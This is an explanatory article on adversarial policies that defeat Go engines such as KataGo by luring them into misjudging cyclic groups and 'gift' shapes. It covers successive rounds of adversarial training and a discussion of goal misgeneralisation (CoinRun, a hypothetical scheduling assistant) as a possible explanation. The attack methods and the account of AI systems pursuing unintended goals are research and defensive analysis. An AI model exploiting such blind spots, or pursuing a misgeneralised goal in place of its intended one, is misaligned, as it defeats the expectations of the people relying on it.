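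Wu was over 70 per cent confident in the fairly broad claim that the main reason for the failure is a combination of convolutional networks and scarce data, even if his account of the counting is wrong in its details.

### The same mistake in other engines

If the cause is this general, other engines should make the same mistake, and Wu found that they did. He tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero) as well as KataGo, entering positions by hand and checking both the policy and value predictions.

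He thinks the adversary beats KataGo much more often than it beats the others mainly because it trained against KataGo, and less because the engines differ in style. Players have since found more engines that lose to the attack. *Vision transformer*, a page on FAR AI's project site, includes the commercial engine Golaxy among them.

These engines all learned largely by playing themselves, and they all use convolutional networks, though for the closed-source Golaxy and FineArt this is only very probable. Because they share both traits, comparing them can't show which one matters. The team behind the attack raised this question in 2023, noting that researchers who study games with several learning players already expect simple self-play to leave weaknesses. Wu said at the time that he had no idea whether a different type of network would do better.

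### Gaps, joints and groups that are not rings

The reader who doubted that the loop was the whole story offered no other mechanism, and Wu's edited positions are strong evidence that closing the loop matters, but they do not show why. KataGo might have learned that a group which completely encloses enemy stones nearly always captures them, which is true in ordinary games. That rule would also fail on a closed ring and work again when a crosscut opened it, even if no count went round the loop.

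KataGo also misjudged a ring with one stone missing, which is harder to explain with the simplest form of Wu's idea. Such a group is a bent chain, so the relay should count its liberties correctly. The hypothesis could still hold if the network passes counts across gaps that it predicts the owner will close.

A later attack gives this some support. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against a KataGo network that had learned to resist earlier ring attacks. The adversary won by drawing the network into large loops held together partly by bamboo joints, a common shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap.

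```
X  .  X
X  .  X
```

If White plays on one of the two empty points in a Black bamboo joint, Black plays on the other and connects the two sides. The stones on either side are not yet one connected group, but a strong player treats them as one. The attack ends with the adversary threatening to split one of the joints in KataGo's loop. KataGo fills the gap, and the adversary captures the entire loop on the next move. KataGo should have captured one of the many adversary stones in atari instead.

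If repeated counting caused this loss, the counts must have followed connections that the network predicted, as well as those already on the board. That is plausible, since a network that did not treat bamboo joints as connected would play very badly. But it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because it now predicts errors on many rings with gaps as well as on closed rings. The clearest cases where it predicts that KataGo will be right are those where an enemy stone has permanently cut the loop.

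Tseng and colleagues classify an earlier version of the adversary, from 227 million training steps, as non-cyclic. It was the first version that could beat Latest without search, and it usually targeted a large group that did not form a loop, so repeated counting can't explain those losses.

The two kinds of failure may be related. The adversary that learned to use bamboo joints started from this early version. It learned to attack rings, but it still left many of its stones in atari and won when KataGo filled its own last liberty. A network that is unreliable about any large group short of liberties would also be unreliable about rings, even if nothing circulated around them.

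The two failures are easier to tell apart when the engine searches. At 4,096 visits, the early method almost never beat Latest, while the ring attack won more than 95 per cent of its games. Together with the crosscut edits, this suggests that loops add a serious error of their own to a more general weakness with large groups.

### A Go engine without the convolutional relay

Tseng and colleagues tested the role of convolutions by replacing them with a vision transformer, keeping KataGo's inputs and output heads. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, here two by two points, and at each layer every patch can use information from every other patch, however far apart they are. Information does not have to travel step by step across the board, so if that relay were the whole cause, the network should have been able to judge rings correctly.

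The researchers trained transformers of 4, 8 and then 16 layers. Each larger network learned first from the smaller ones' games, then from its own self-play. None trained on games played by a convolutional network, because those games could have passed on the blind spot. The run took 563 GPU-days, less than 4 per cent of the lower estimate for Latest.

The resulting engine was strong but needed a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest rating any human had reached, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. At the higher setting, it beat one professional, Yilun Yang, and split two games with another, Ryan Li.

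The transformer also lost to ring attacks. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. That rate is low, but the adversary loses to novices and should not have won any. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, a new version won 78 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting without help from a computer.

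In one game described on the *Vision transformer* page, the transformer completed its ring at move 248 and captured the stones inside it at move 255, which is normally how a player saves a ring. The adversary then played back into the empty space and built a new group there. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and it lost it at move 335.

One reader of *Beyond the Board* had suspected that convolutions were inherently vulnerable but gave up that view after this result. The reader added that the attack on the transformer looked different, so the original attack might still have depended partly on convolutions. As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-block convolutional network with a similar recipe, and the adversary that had learned to beat the transformer easily beat this network too. The adversary had evidently found a weakness that both types of network share.

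Both networks became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering. They lost to the original adversary more often as they became stronger at ordinary Go. One would expect this if the error came with a method that is useful for judging ordinary groups. At equal strength, the transformer was slightly less vulnerable than the control.

### What the transformer result leaves open

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause of the weakness. Their experiment does show that a network without convolutions can misjudge rings. It also removes Wu's main reason for expecting a relay, which was that a convolutional network has no other way to move information.

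It does not show that the transformer counts correctly. A transformer can use information from the whole board at once, but it doesn't have to, and it might still learn to add up liberties between neighbouring patches. In the illustration above, the total went wrong after only seven steps, and this network has 16 layers. The rest of Wu's explanation, that rings are rare, applies fully to the transformer, because its self-play did not include the special starting positions that KataGo's developers had added.

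A network of 16 layers might also be too shallow. Tracing which stones belong together around a large loop takes several steps, even when each step can reach the whole board. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might avoid the error but doubt that a slightly deeper one would. The adversary still beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, where the task should be easier. Tseng and colleagues also built a ring by hand on an 11-by-11 board that the transformer misjudged at 512 visits. This single position shows that the error can occur at that size but not how often.

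With convolutions set aside, Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause. An engine that plays only copies of itself may never discover certain ways of killing groups. They also say the problem could lie with deep learning more generally.

### Hybrid networks and human games

Another experiment casts doubt on self-play as the sole cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared two networks of ten blocks each. One was purely convolutional, and the other, a hybrid called ResTNet, had seven convolutional blocks with three transformer blocks placed between and after them. For the full-sized board, both learned from a million games between strong human amateurs, with no self-play.

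The researchers took 24 of the adversary's published games against KataGo and had each network play on from a position in each game where a ring was already on the board. They played every position 30 times, for 720 games per network. The adversary succeeded against the convolutional network in 70.44 per cent of games and against the hybrid in 23.91 per cent.

Both networks also had an ownership head, and Ju and colleagues published its forecasts for one of the rings. These forecasts are the closest available substitute for KataGo ownership maps, which nobody seems to have published. The convolutional network assigned the doomed stones to the player who was about to lose them, while the hybrid assigned them correctly. The ownership head plays no part in choosing moves, so the convolutional network's error was in reading the board.

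Across all the games, the mean squared error of these forecasts was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. The true value at each point is 1 or −1, so a completely wrong forecast has a squared error of 4, and a forecast of 0, which favours neither player, has an error of 1. If the average covers only the stones of the rings, as the description suggests, the convolutional network's forecasts were usually confident and wrong. The hybrid's forecasts were no better on average than forecasting 0 at every point.

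A convolutional network trained only on human games misjudged rings, and so did a transformer trained only on its own games, so neither convolutions nor self-play can be necessary for the mistake. Both networks had few examples of rings to learn from. Strong amateurs can usually tell when a ring is in danger, so when a ring did appear in the human games, the result was more likely to reflect its true status than in KataGo's self-play. The network trained on those games still failed to learn the right rule. Ju and colleagues don't say how many rings the million human games contained.

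The gap between their two networks also suggests that architecture affects how bad the problem is. Both trained on the same games, but the hybrid, which could look across the whole board, did much better. Its accuracy in predicting the outcome of ladders also rose, from 59 to 80 per cent, so the improvement wasn't specific to loops. But the hybrid never faced an adversary trained to beat it. Such training raised the win rate against Tseng and colleagues' transformer from a few per cent to 78 per cent, so the 23.91 per cent figure probably understates the hybrid's vulnerability.

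KataGo has since begun to use transformers. Its release notes of 25 May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training them, though the playing engine could not yet run them. By August, the project had released transformer networks for general use. In *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, credits them with fewer misreadings in complicated fights.

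There appear to be no published results for these networks on cyclic groups. If they do well, it will be hard to say why, because KataGo's training games now include cyclic groups. To isolate the effect of the new design, researchers would need to train a transformer and a convolutional network of equal strength on the same games with those positions removed, then train a new adversary against each.

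## Why did adversarial training fix only part of the problem?

KataGo's developers began training the engine on ring positions in December 2022. The retrained networks soon beat the original adversary almost every time, but researchers then trained new adversaries that beat them, mostly by capturing slightly different rings. The same thing happened after each further round of training up to 2024. The networks learned to handle the rings in their training games without learning to judge rings in general.

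### KataGo's own defence

Wang and colleagues had stopped their earlier passing attack by adding a rule about when KataGo could pass. No similarly simple rule works for cyclic groups, because some are safe and others are dead, so KataGo had to learn the difference from examples.

From December 2022, according to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. As online players found other forms of the cyclic group, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo played both sides of these games, and the training targets stayed the same.

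Wu's sets of contrasting positions contain the same group with different numbers of liberties or eyes, so the network has to use the features that decide the outcome. If every ring in the training games were dead, the network could score well by treating all rings as dead, and it would then give up rings it could save.

Self-play from such positions can still train KataGo on the wrong result if neither copy finds the capture. Starting with the ring already on the board makes this less likely, because the search does not have to look as far ahead.

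The training worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, the adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games (5.9 per cent) against KataGo's network playing without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo used search.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the adversary against the May 2023 network. After another 168 million training steps, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47 per cent) at 4,096 visits. The project page *Early adversarial training* reports 7 wins in 40 games (17.5 per cent) at 100,000 visits. With so few games, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 33 per cent.

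The adversary still captured rings, but it now built them near the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every point on the board, so the new location alone probably does not explain the result. The stones around the ring would have changed as well.

### New rings against newer networks

Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on KataGo's strongest network from December 2023. They estimated that it had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network. They started from the adversary that had beaten the May network and trained it against a series of KataGo networks released from August 2023 onwards. The resulting adversary, called continuous-adversary, won 65 per cent of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536.

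This adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, including a distinctive double cut. The researchers suspect that it had to use a narrower method because adversarial training had left fewer ways to win. In one sampled game at 65,536 visits, KataGo had loosely surrounded the inner stones by move 98. Its last chance to save the ring came at move 210, and the adversary captured the ring at move 217.

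In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training games. Until then, continuous-adversary had beaten every KataGo network of that design that the researchers tried. Its win rate fell soon afterwards, and against the May 2024 network it won only 3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Given this timing, ordinary training is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. They call it big-adversary because it lures KataGo into a larger, oblong ring. After relatively little extra training, it won 56 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits.

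| KataGo network | Adversary | Extra training (GPU-days) | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | about 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | continuous-adversary | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | big-adversary | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Both later adversaries started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network, so their extra training was in addition to the training it had already received.

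Each row has a different adversary, so the rising win rates do not mean that KataGo became easier to beat. Big-adversary won 35 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained to beat that network. It also worked against older networks of the same design. KataGo was therefore misplaying these larger rings before the February 2024 repair, which did not cover them.

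Tseng and colleagues say that retraining the original adversary raised its win rate against the defended KataGo from 0 to 92 per cent, but they do not give a visit count. None of their ring attacks on KataGo's official networks won more than 75 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the 92 per cent almost certainly comes from games with less search. An appendix similarly reports a 91 per cent win rate for continuous-adversary without a visit count, next to its 65 per cent at 4,096 visits.

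The researchers estimate that 64 visits of search are enough for the December 2023 network to pass the highest rating any human has reached. An attack that works only at a few hundred visits therefore still beats an engine that is superhuman against ordinary opponents.

### Pelrine against the retrained network

Kellin Pelrine also learned these attacks from the game records and again played without a computer's help. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits by copying continuous-adversary. When he copied big-adversary, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

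The project page *Positional adversarial training* describes both wins. In the first, Pelrine's move 277 threatened to cut off the tail of KataGo's ring and filled one of the ring's liberties. If KataGo had connected the tail, it would have lost the whole ring. It played elsewhere and lost only the tail. It could then have saved the ring by capturing some of Pelrine's stones inside it, and would still have been well ahead, but it played elsewhere again at move 280 and lost the ring.

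KataGo avoided the first trap and then missed a simpler defence, so the retrained network may have detected some of the danger without judging it correctly. KataGo also chose the wrong move at the critical point when given 4,096 visits.

In the game at 4,096 visits, KataGo made an eye for its ring at move 142, possibly in response to the threat, although it still had points to gain elsewhere and several ways to run away. But at move 232 it missed a chance to force a seki, a standoff in which neither player can capture the other's group. It would then have had time to capture one of the other groups around the ring.

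### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not use a ring. They took an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to use rings and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary, gift-adversary, won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

The boards below illustrate the idea in a corner. The left column and bottom row are at the edge of the board. X is the adversary (Black) and O is KataGo (White).

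```
Before          Gift            Capture
X  X  O  O      X  X  O  O      X  X  O  O
.  O  .  O      O  O  .  O      .  .  X  O
```

White adds a stone in the corner, leaving two white stones with a single liberty. Black fills that liberty and captures both. White cannot immediately recapture by playing to the left of the black stone, because that would restore the first board. The ko rule used in these games forbids repeating a board, even though it would now be Black's turn instead of White's. Unless White can first make a threat elsewhere that Black has to answer, Black plays to the left of the stone next and has an eye in the corner. White could have prevented this by filling the gap between its own stones.

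An extra eye can bring a dead group back to life. In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the gift was still harmless. At move 263, the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so any further gift there would give the adversary's group a second eye. KataGo made that gift at move 344, and by move 347 the group was alive. KataGo then lost the game by making another gift on the left side at move 366.

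The gift would not have helped KataGo even if the rules had let it recapture. KataGo's input also marks the points where the ko rule forbids a move.

Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions did not change when he switched to a different version of the ko rule. The rule decides who wins there, so the predictions must be wrong under at least one version. He says similar shapes are fairly common in real games but are usually harmless because the moves come in a different order. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape was safe and applied this too widely.

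The error that gift-adversary exploits is a misreading of the position, but a shallower one than the error about cyclic groups. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits. The error was also easier to fix. After the developer added gift positions to the training games in February 2024, the May 2024 network lost none of 200 games to gift-adversary at 512 visits.

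Each adversary had 600 visits per move in these tests and KataGo had 512, so the adversaries might have won by looking further ahead. Tseng and colleagues tested this by reducing the adversaries' search. The three that did best at low visit counts, gift-adversary and two ring adversaries, still won 13 to 29 per cent of their games with no search and 55 to 91 per cent with 64 visits. Searching more than KataGo therefore cannot explain most of their wins.

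Older KataGo networks also misjudge the gift positions, according to Wu, but gift-adversary never beat Latest, even when Latest used only 4 visits. An adversary may fail against a network that shares the blind spot because it cannot steer the game into a position that exposes it.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could only add positions after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to get ahead of the attackers with iterated adversarial training, which repeats the cycle of attack and defence. They started with Latest and the original ring adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the current adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

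KataGo played complete games against the adversary instead of starting from prepared positions. These made up 18 per cent of its training games, compared with well under 1 per cent in the official programme. The rest were ordinary self-play, to preserve its strength. In the games against the adversary, KataGo learned only from its own moves, so those games supplied about 10 per cent of the training data. In earlier trials, a much larger share had weakened KataGo at ordinary Go, and a much smaller one had slowed its learning.

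These games also avoid the weakness of self-play from ring positions. KataGo's opponent knows how to capture the ring, so KataGo usually loses if it makes a mistake.

With 256 visits, KataGo soon learned to beat each new adversary more than 95 per cent of the time, and it kept beating the earlier ones, whose games were still in its training data. But it rarely reached 100 per cent, and it did much worse with little or no search. In the ninth round, its win rate at 300 visits stayed at about 97 per cent, while its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49 to 74 per cent. The network was therefore still learning about cyclic groups after the results with search had stopped improving.

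The adversaries kept finding new variations. The first put a small living group inside a ring that had an eye. The second built a very large group inside the ring. The fourth to sixth took territory and let KataGo cut off a small group at its edge. The next two used ko fights, and the ninth used a small diamond-shaped group.

The ninth adversary won 59 per cent of its games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. That version had trained against the first eight adversaries but not the ninth. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66 per cent of its games to Latest, the network it had started from.

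The researchers then tested the defended network against atari-adversary, which had played no part in the nine rounds and started from the same early version as gift-adversary. It was trained with less than 5 per cent of the compute used to train the defended network, and its attack used the large loops with bamboo joints described earlier. It won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another new adversary, which starts by passing several times, also lost most of its effect between 512 and 4,096 visits.

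The nine rounds had not made KataGo safe even at 65,536 visits, where the ninth adversary still won 42 per cent of its games, although the two newcomers' results alone might suggest that enough search would protect it. Like the newcomers, the ninth adversary had trained only against opponents with up to 512 visits, but its method held up far better against more search.

Tseng and colleagues think that how well an adversary does depends heavily on where it starts and what it happens to find first. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against deep search. An adversary's failure is therefore weak evidence that its opponent is safe, because a longer run or a different starting point might succeed.

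### Why each repair stayed narrow

Wu's explanation starts with how many kinds of fight can involve a ring. The ring may be large or small, and tightly or loosely connected, with a large eye, a small eye or no eye. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may be racing against groups outside it. Each group's liberties matter, a ko may affect their count, and one ring may contain another.

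Ten of these features with only two options each would allow 1,024 combinations, and most have more than two options. Once an adversary finds a combination that KataGo misjudges, it can keep using it without exploring the rest, so training against that adversary repairs only a small part of the problem.

Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, and KataGo handles them very well because self-play produces them constantly. Wu thinks the difficulty is that too little of this skill carries over to rings. KataGo has to learn about rings mainly from examples of rings, which are rare in self-play.

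Humans do not need a separate lesson for each of the nine adversaries. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur could defend against all the ring attacks in almost every game by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. The stones inside have few liberties, and the adversary has no good way to defend them.

Games between networks and adversaries that had not trained against each other give some idea of how much the repairs overlap. The ninth adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 66 per cent of games at 256 visits and 36 per cent at 4,096, although it had never trained against that network. Continuous-adversary won only 5 per cent of its games against the final network from the nine rounds. KataGo's resistance to continuous-adversary improved steadily over the first four rounds but did not improve further over the last five.

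Adding positions to the training games can work well when the problem is small. Early versions of KataGo misplayed an opening sequence called the Flying Dagger, and the developers fixed this by adding positions from that sequence. The researchers' vision transformer trained without those positions and lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after he played the same opening. Even a complicated opening sequence offers far fewer possibilities than there are ways to build a ring.

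Games with rings made up a far larger share of training in the nine rounds than in KataGo's official programme, but the resulting network still lost to the next variation, so a shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation. The games also lacked variety, because KataGo faced one adversary at a time and each adversary started from the previous one.

Tseng and colleagues blame self-play for this shortage of variety. They suggest training against a population of different players, or using methods that approach unbeatable play more directly, such as the one DeepMind used for the board game Stratego. They did not test either approach in Go.

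They also suggest finding attacks with less compute. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defences took 282. With a faster way of producing varied attacks, the same amount of compute could cover many more kinds of ring. It is unknown whether any number of examples would be enough.

Wu's proposed counting error could also explain why the repairs were narrow, if the network learned to discount the inflated count only for the kinds of ring in its training games. The activation comparisons are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

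### What a partial repair suggests about the fault

KataGo's developers changed the positions in the training games but kept the reward the same. The network then learned to judge and play many rings correctly, so the existing targets were enough once it had relevant examples. This is what one would expect if KataGo had always been trying to win but lacked experience with rings.

The improvement does not rule out a misdirected goal. The policy head might have learned a habit that usually won in self-play but led it to neglect rings. Training on ring positions could correct such a habit, as well as a bad judgement, without any change to the reward, because the habit would lose games there.

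The improvement in the network's forecasts for cyclic groups is more informative, because it means the earlier forecasts were wrong. A separate flaw in the policy head could still have contributed to the losses.

The failure to generalise is harder to interpret. A network that judged each kind of ring by its appearance would need separate training on each, but so might a network with many separate bad habits. Tests that only record who won cannot distinguish these two explanations.

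### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an adversary trained against a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024. KataGo released its first larger 28-block network that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test it because their software would have needed substantial changes to run it. The latest measured weakness in an official KataGo network is therefore big-adversary's 56 per cent win rate at 65,536 visits, from more than two years ago.

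KataGo has become much stronger since then. Its training site announced a strong 28-block network on 22 March 2026, trained mostly on the project's public data with a new optimiser. A 40-block network with 768 channels followed on 8 April, and in July 2026 the site listed it as the strongest network with a reliable rating. None of the site's announcements mentions a test against ring attacks.

Those ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they could miss a weakness that all the networks share. The defended network from the nine rounds was slightly weaker than Latest by this kind of measure, but much better against the original ring attack.

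The KataGo engine has also changed, and the release notes for version 1.16.4, from October 2025, list an experimental cache of evaluations. The cache can help an analysis get past a blind spot, but it does not retrain the network. The transformer networks followed in August 2026, and in the same month KaTrain, a popular program for playing and reviewing games with KataGo, began to include engine version 1.18.1.

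The new networks may well resist all the published adversaries, because the developers have been adding ring positions to the training games since 2022. But the May 2024 network also resisted the earlier adversaries, and big-adversary beat it after 293 GPU-days of extra training. It is unknown whether an adversary could now beat a 2026 network, or how much training it would need.

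## Could the engine be pursuing something other than winning?

KataGo's developers improved its handling of rings by adding positions to its training games, without changing what the training rewarded. That would be expected if KataGo had been misreading rings. However, the same kind of retraining can also correct a program that reads a situation correctly but pursues the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

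### How a program learns the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The program was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which lay at the far right of every training level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Going right had always led to the coin in training, so the program could do well without learning which of the two earned the reward.

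The program was much more likely to go for the coin when just 2 per cent of its training levels had randomly placed coins. KataGo improved after training with a similarly small share of ring positions, so its improvement is as consistent with a wrong goal as with a misreading.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the program could have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. In one of their examples, a program that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order learned to follow an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took the spheres in the wrong order, the program followed it and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. They class this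 second failure as one of capability, because no goal explains it.

Under their provisional test, a program is capable of a task if it becomes good at it with little extra training compared with learning it from scratch. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of attack and defence, KataGo learned to beat each adversary with extra training that took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train Latest. By this measure, Latest was capable of defending the rings it lost. But the retrained program then lost to the next kind of ring, so the training may have taught it new cases rather than revealed a skill it already had.

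Shah and colleagues also look for a goal that one can attribute to the program, meaning a non-trivial task it performs almost perfectly. The CoinRun program is very good at reaching the right-hand end. KataGo's lost games suggest no such task. The task can't be collecting points, since KataGo often loses these games by more than 100 points. It is unlikely to be building rings, because they are rare in ordinary self-play and the adversary has to lure KataGo into making them.

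Behaviour alone can't settle the question. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares two explanations of a program's behaviour $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ is a reward the program might be pursuing, $d$ is a fixed rule it might be following without any goal, and $\eta$ is the prior weight on each possibility. If the program earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger number, the test classifies the failure as goal misgeneralisation. A misread ring and a wrong goal can produce the same moves, and the test then classifies both the same way, so telling them apart requires evidence from KataGo's forecasts and activations.

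### What a wrong goal looks like in a forecast

A program's forecasts may not show which goal guides its moves. The CoinRun program had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward, much like KataGo's policy and value heads. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were far higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor carried on through it in all 114 trials, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

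KataGo's value head has one task, which is to predict who wins. It might similarly overrate any closed ring, whatever it predicts about the ring's survival, and its forecasts on the minimal pairs would fit this because they changed when the loop closed. But it would then be wrongly predicting wins for the rings' owners, which is an error about the position. The policy head could still have a habit that conflicts with a correct forecast, as the CoinRun actor conflicted with its critic.

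More search should also affect misperception and wrong goals differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a program that plans ahead usually generalises better if its model of the world improves, but if its estimate of reward has a systematic bias, better planning can make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. KataGo lost to the adversary less often when it searched more, which favours misperception. This is weaker evidence against wrong goals that depend on keeping the ring, because an engine with those goals would also avoid the capture if its search found it.

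### Four explanations compared

KataGo may also lose cyclic groups because its search stops too soon to see the capture, even though the network's estimates are otherwise sound. Or it may play loosely because it is far ahead. Neither explanation requires KataGo to misread the ring or pursue the wrong goal. The table gives the simplest version of each account.

| Test | Misperception | Misdirected goal in the policy head | Short search horizon | Loose style when ahead | Result so far |
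|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast once the ring is lost | Win | Loss | Win until the search reaches the capture | Loss | Tested: often a win at over 99% |
| Forecast when an enemy stone cuts a dead ring | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | Tested: changes sharply in two pairs |
| Much deeper search | Corrects the move, often slowly | Corrects it quickly | Corrects it once the search is deep enough | Little effect | Tested: usually corrects it, often slowly |
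| Ownership forecast for a dead ring | Ring's owner | Opponent | No clear prediction | Opponent | Tested on another convolutional network: ring's owner |
| Same trap in a close game | Neglects the ring | Neglects the ring | Neglects the ring | Defends | Not tested separately |
| Status signal inside the network changed to "dead" | Defends | Little change | Little change | Little change | Untested |

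A short horizon cannot explain why cutting the loop changes the network's forecast, because the capture is equally far away whether or not the loop is cut, and the researchers ran the networks without search. It also fails to explain why KataGo, at 5,000 visits, missed traps only three moves deep.

The loose-style account has some basis in how KataGo plays. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which explains the attack to human players, describes KataGo playing elsewhere with the small, slack moves that AlphaGo made when it estimated that it was far ahead. An engine that seeks only to win values a win by 3 points as much as a win by 30, so it loses nothing by playing slack moves. But an engine that evaluated the danger correctly would stop playing loosely before it lost the ring. The post concludes that KataGo is probably misjudging the ring's safety.

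Loose play can still help an attacker. The project site *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo with the gift attack. KataGo controlled more of the centre and did not fight hard for more territory, so Pelrine took the left and bottom sides fairly easily. Some of his earlier attempts had failed because he had too few points even after receiving a gift. In this game, KataGo's loose play kept the score close enough for one mistake to decide the result.

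### An accurate forecast about the wrong opponent

The forecasts are the best evidence for misperception, but they have a weakness. The value head learned from the results of self-play, so what it estimates is closer to

$$v(s)\approx P(\text{win}\mid s,\ \text{both sides play like KataGo})$$

than to the result of position $s$ with best play. Suppose a copy of KataGo attacking a doomed ring would find the capture in only one game out of a hundred. A forecast of 99 per cent would then be exactly right about self-play, and wrong only about an opponent who knows the trick.

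The training settings make this plausible. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's distributed training used 1,500 visits for its full searches and 250 for its smaller ones. With a similar amount of search, KataGo missed the defence in test positions taken from its lost games. But those positions test the defender, and the objection also requires a copy of KataGo to miss the winning attack.

The minimal pairs do not refute the objection by themselves. The forecasts might differ because copies of KataGo really would capture the ring on the cut board and miss it on the closed one. But the loop makes no difference to the best moves on the hand-built pair, so the copies would be making a mistake that depends on the loop. The attacking copy would make it while far behind, with every reason to capture a large group, so a loose style when ahead could not explain it. If the objection holds, the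 misreading is therefore in the players whose games the value head learned from, rather than in its forecast.

Deeper search looks for the opponent's strongest replies, whereas the value head forecasts the result of self-play. When the search finds the capture, KataGo usually changes its move. This shows that the engine responds to the danger once it finds it, but not that the value head's original forecast was wrong about self-play.

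Retraining doesn't settle the question either. When games start with the ring already on the board, both copies become more likely to find the capture, so the results change, and so do the forecasts. This would happen whether the original forecasts were wrong about self-play or right about how the copies played before retraining. The ownership head can't settle the question because its training targets also come from self-play.

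Researchers could check the objection by having Latest play both sides from positions with a doomed ring, using the visit counts from its training, and recording how often the ring's owner wins. If the owner won about 99 per cent of the games, the value head would have been accurate about what it learned to predict. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

KataGo would still have a problem, because its search uses the forecast as an estimate of how good the position is. Shah and colleagues illustrate the general risk with a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic that Alice liked to meet her friends in restaurants, and that keeps booking tables during the pandemic. Some conditions never varied in its training, so it never learned which of them its behaviour should depend on. In KataGo's self-play, the opponent was always a copy of KataGo. One could say that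 KataGo learned to beat itself, which was equivalent to learning to win only as long as its opponents played the way it did.

That is the most plausible sense in which KataGo pursues something other than winning, but KataGo would still be misreading the position. If the network had information that the ring was dead and still correctly predicted a win in self-play, its copies would have to be failing to use the same information. The proposed probe for ring status could look for that information without relying on self-play results.

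### Does seeking points make KataGo careless?

KataGo's search favours a larger final margin as well as a win. Most other engines that learn from self-play optimise only for winning, but Wu included the margin to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games. An engine that keeps playing for points when it is far ahead may leave more of its opponent's moves unanswered.

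The size of the effect follows from the utility that Wu published. Suppose KataGo is far ahead and has to choose between making its ring safe and gaining five points elsewhere. With the score weight at 0.4, giving up the five points costs about

$$0.4\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{5}{19}\right)\approx 0.066$$

If the ring dies, the win becomes a loss, which lowers KataGo's utility by 2, and a 150-point fall in the margin lowers it by roughly another 0.37. Let $q$ be KataGo's estimate of the chance that the ring will die if KataGo plays elsewhere. Playing elsewhere looks better whenever $2.37q<0.066$, or $q$ is below about 3 per cent. This simplified calculation treats the margins as certain, whereas KataGo's search allows for uncertainty about the score.

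An engine that sought only to win would defend against even a 1 per cent danger, provided that defending didn't put the game at risk in some other way. KataGo also seeks points, which can give it a reason to leave its ring undefended, but only when it already rates the danger as very small. In the lost games it often put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, so it rated the danger as small enough for points to outweigh it, and it would have defended if that estimate had been accurate.

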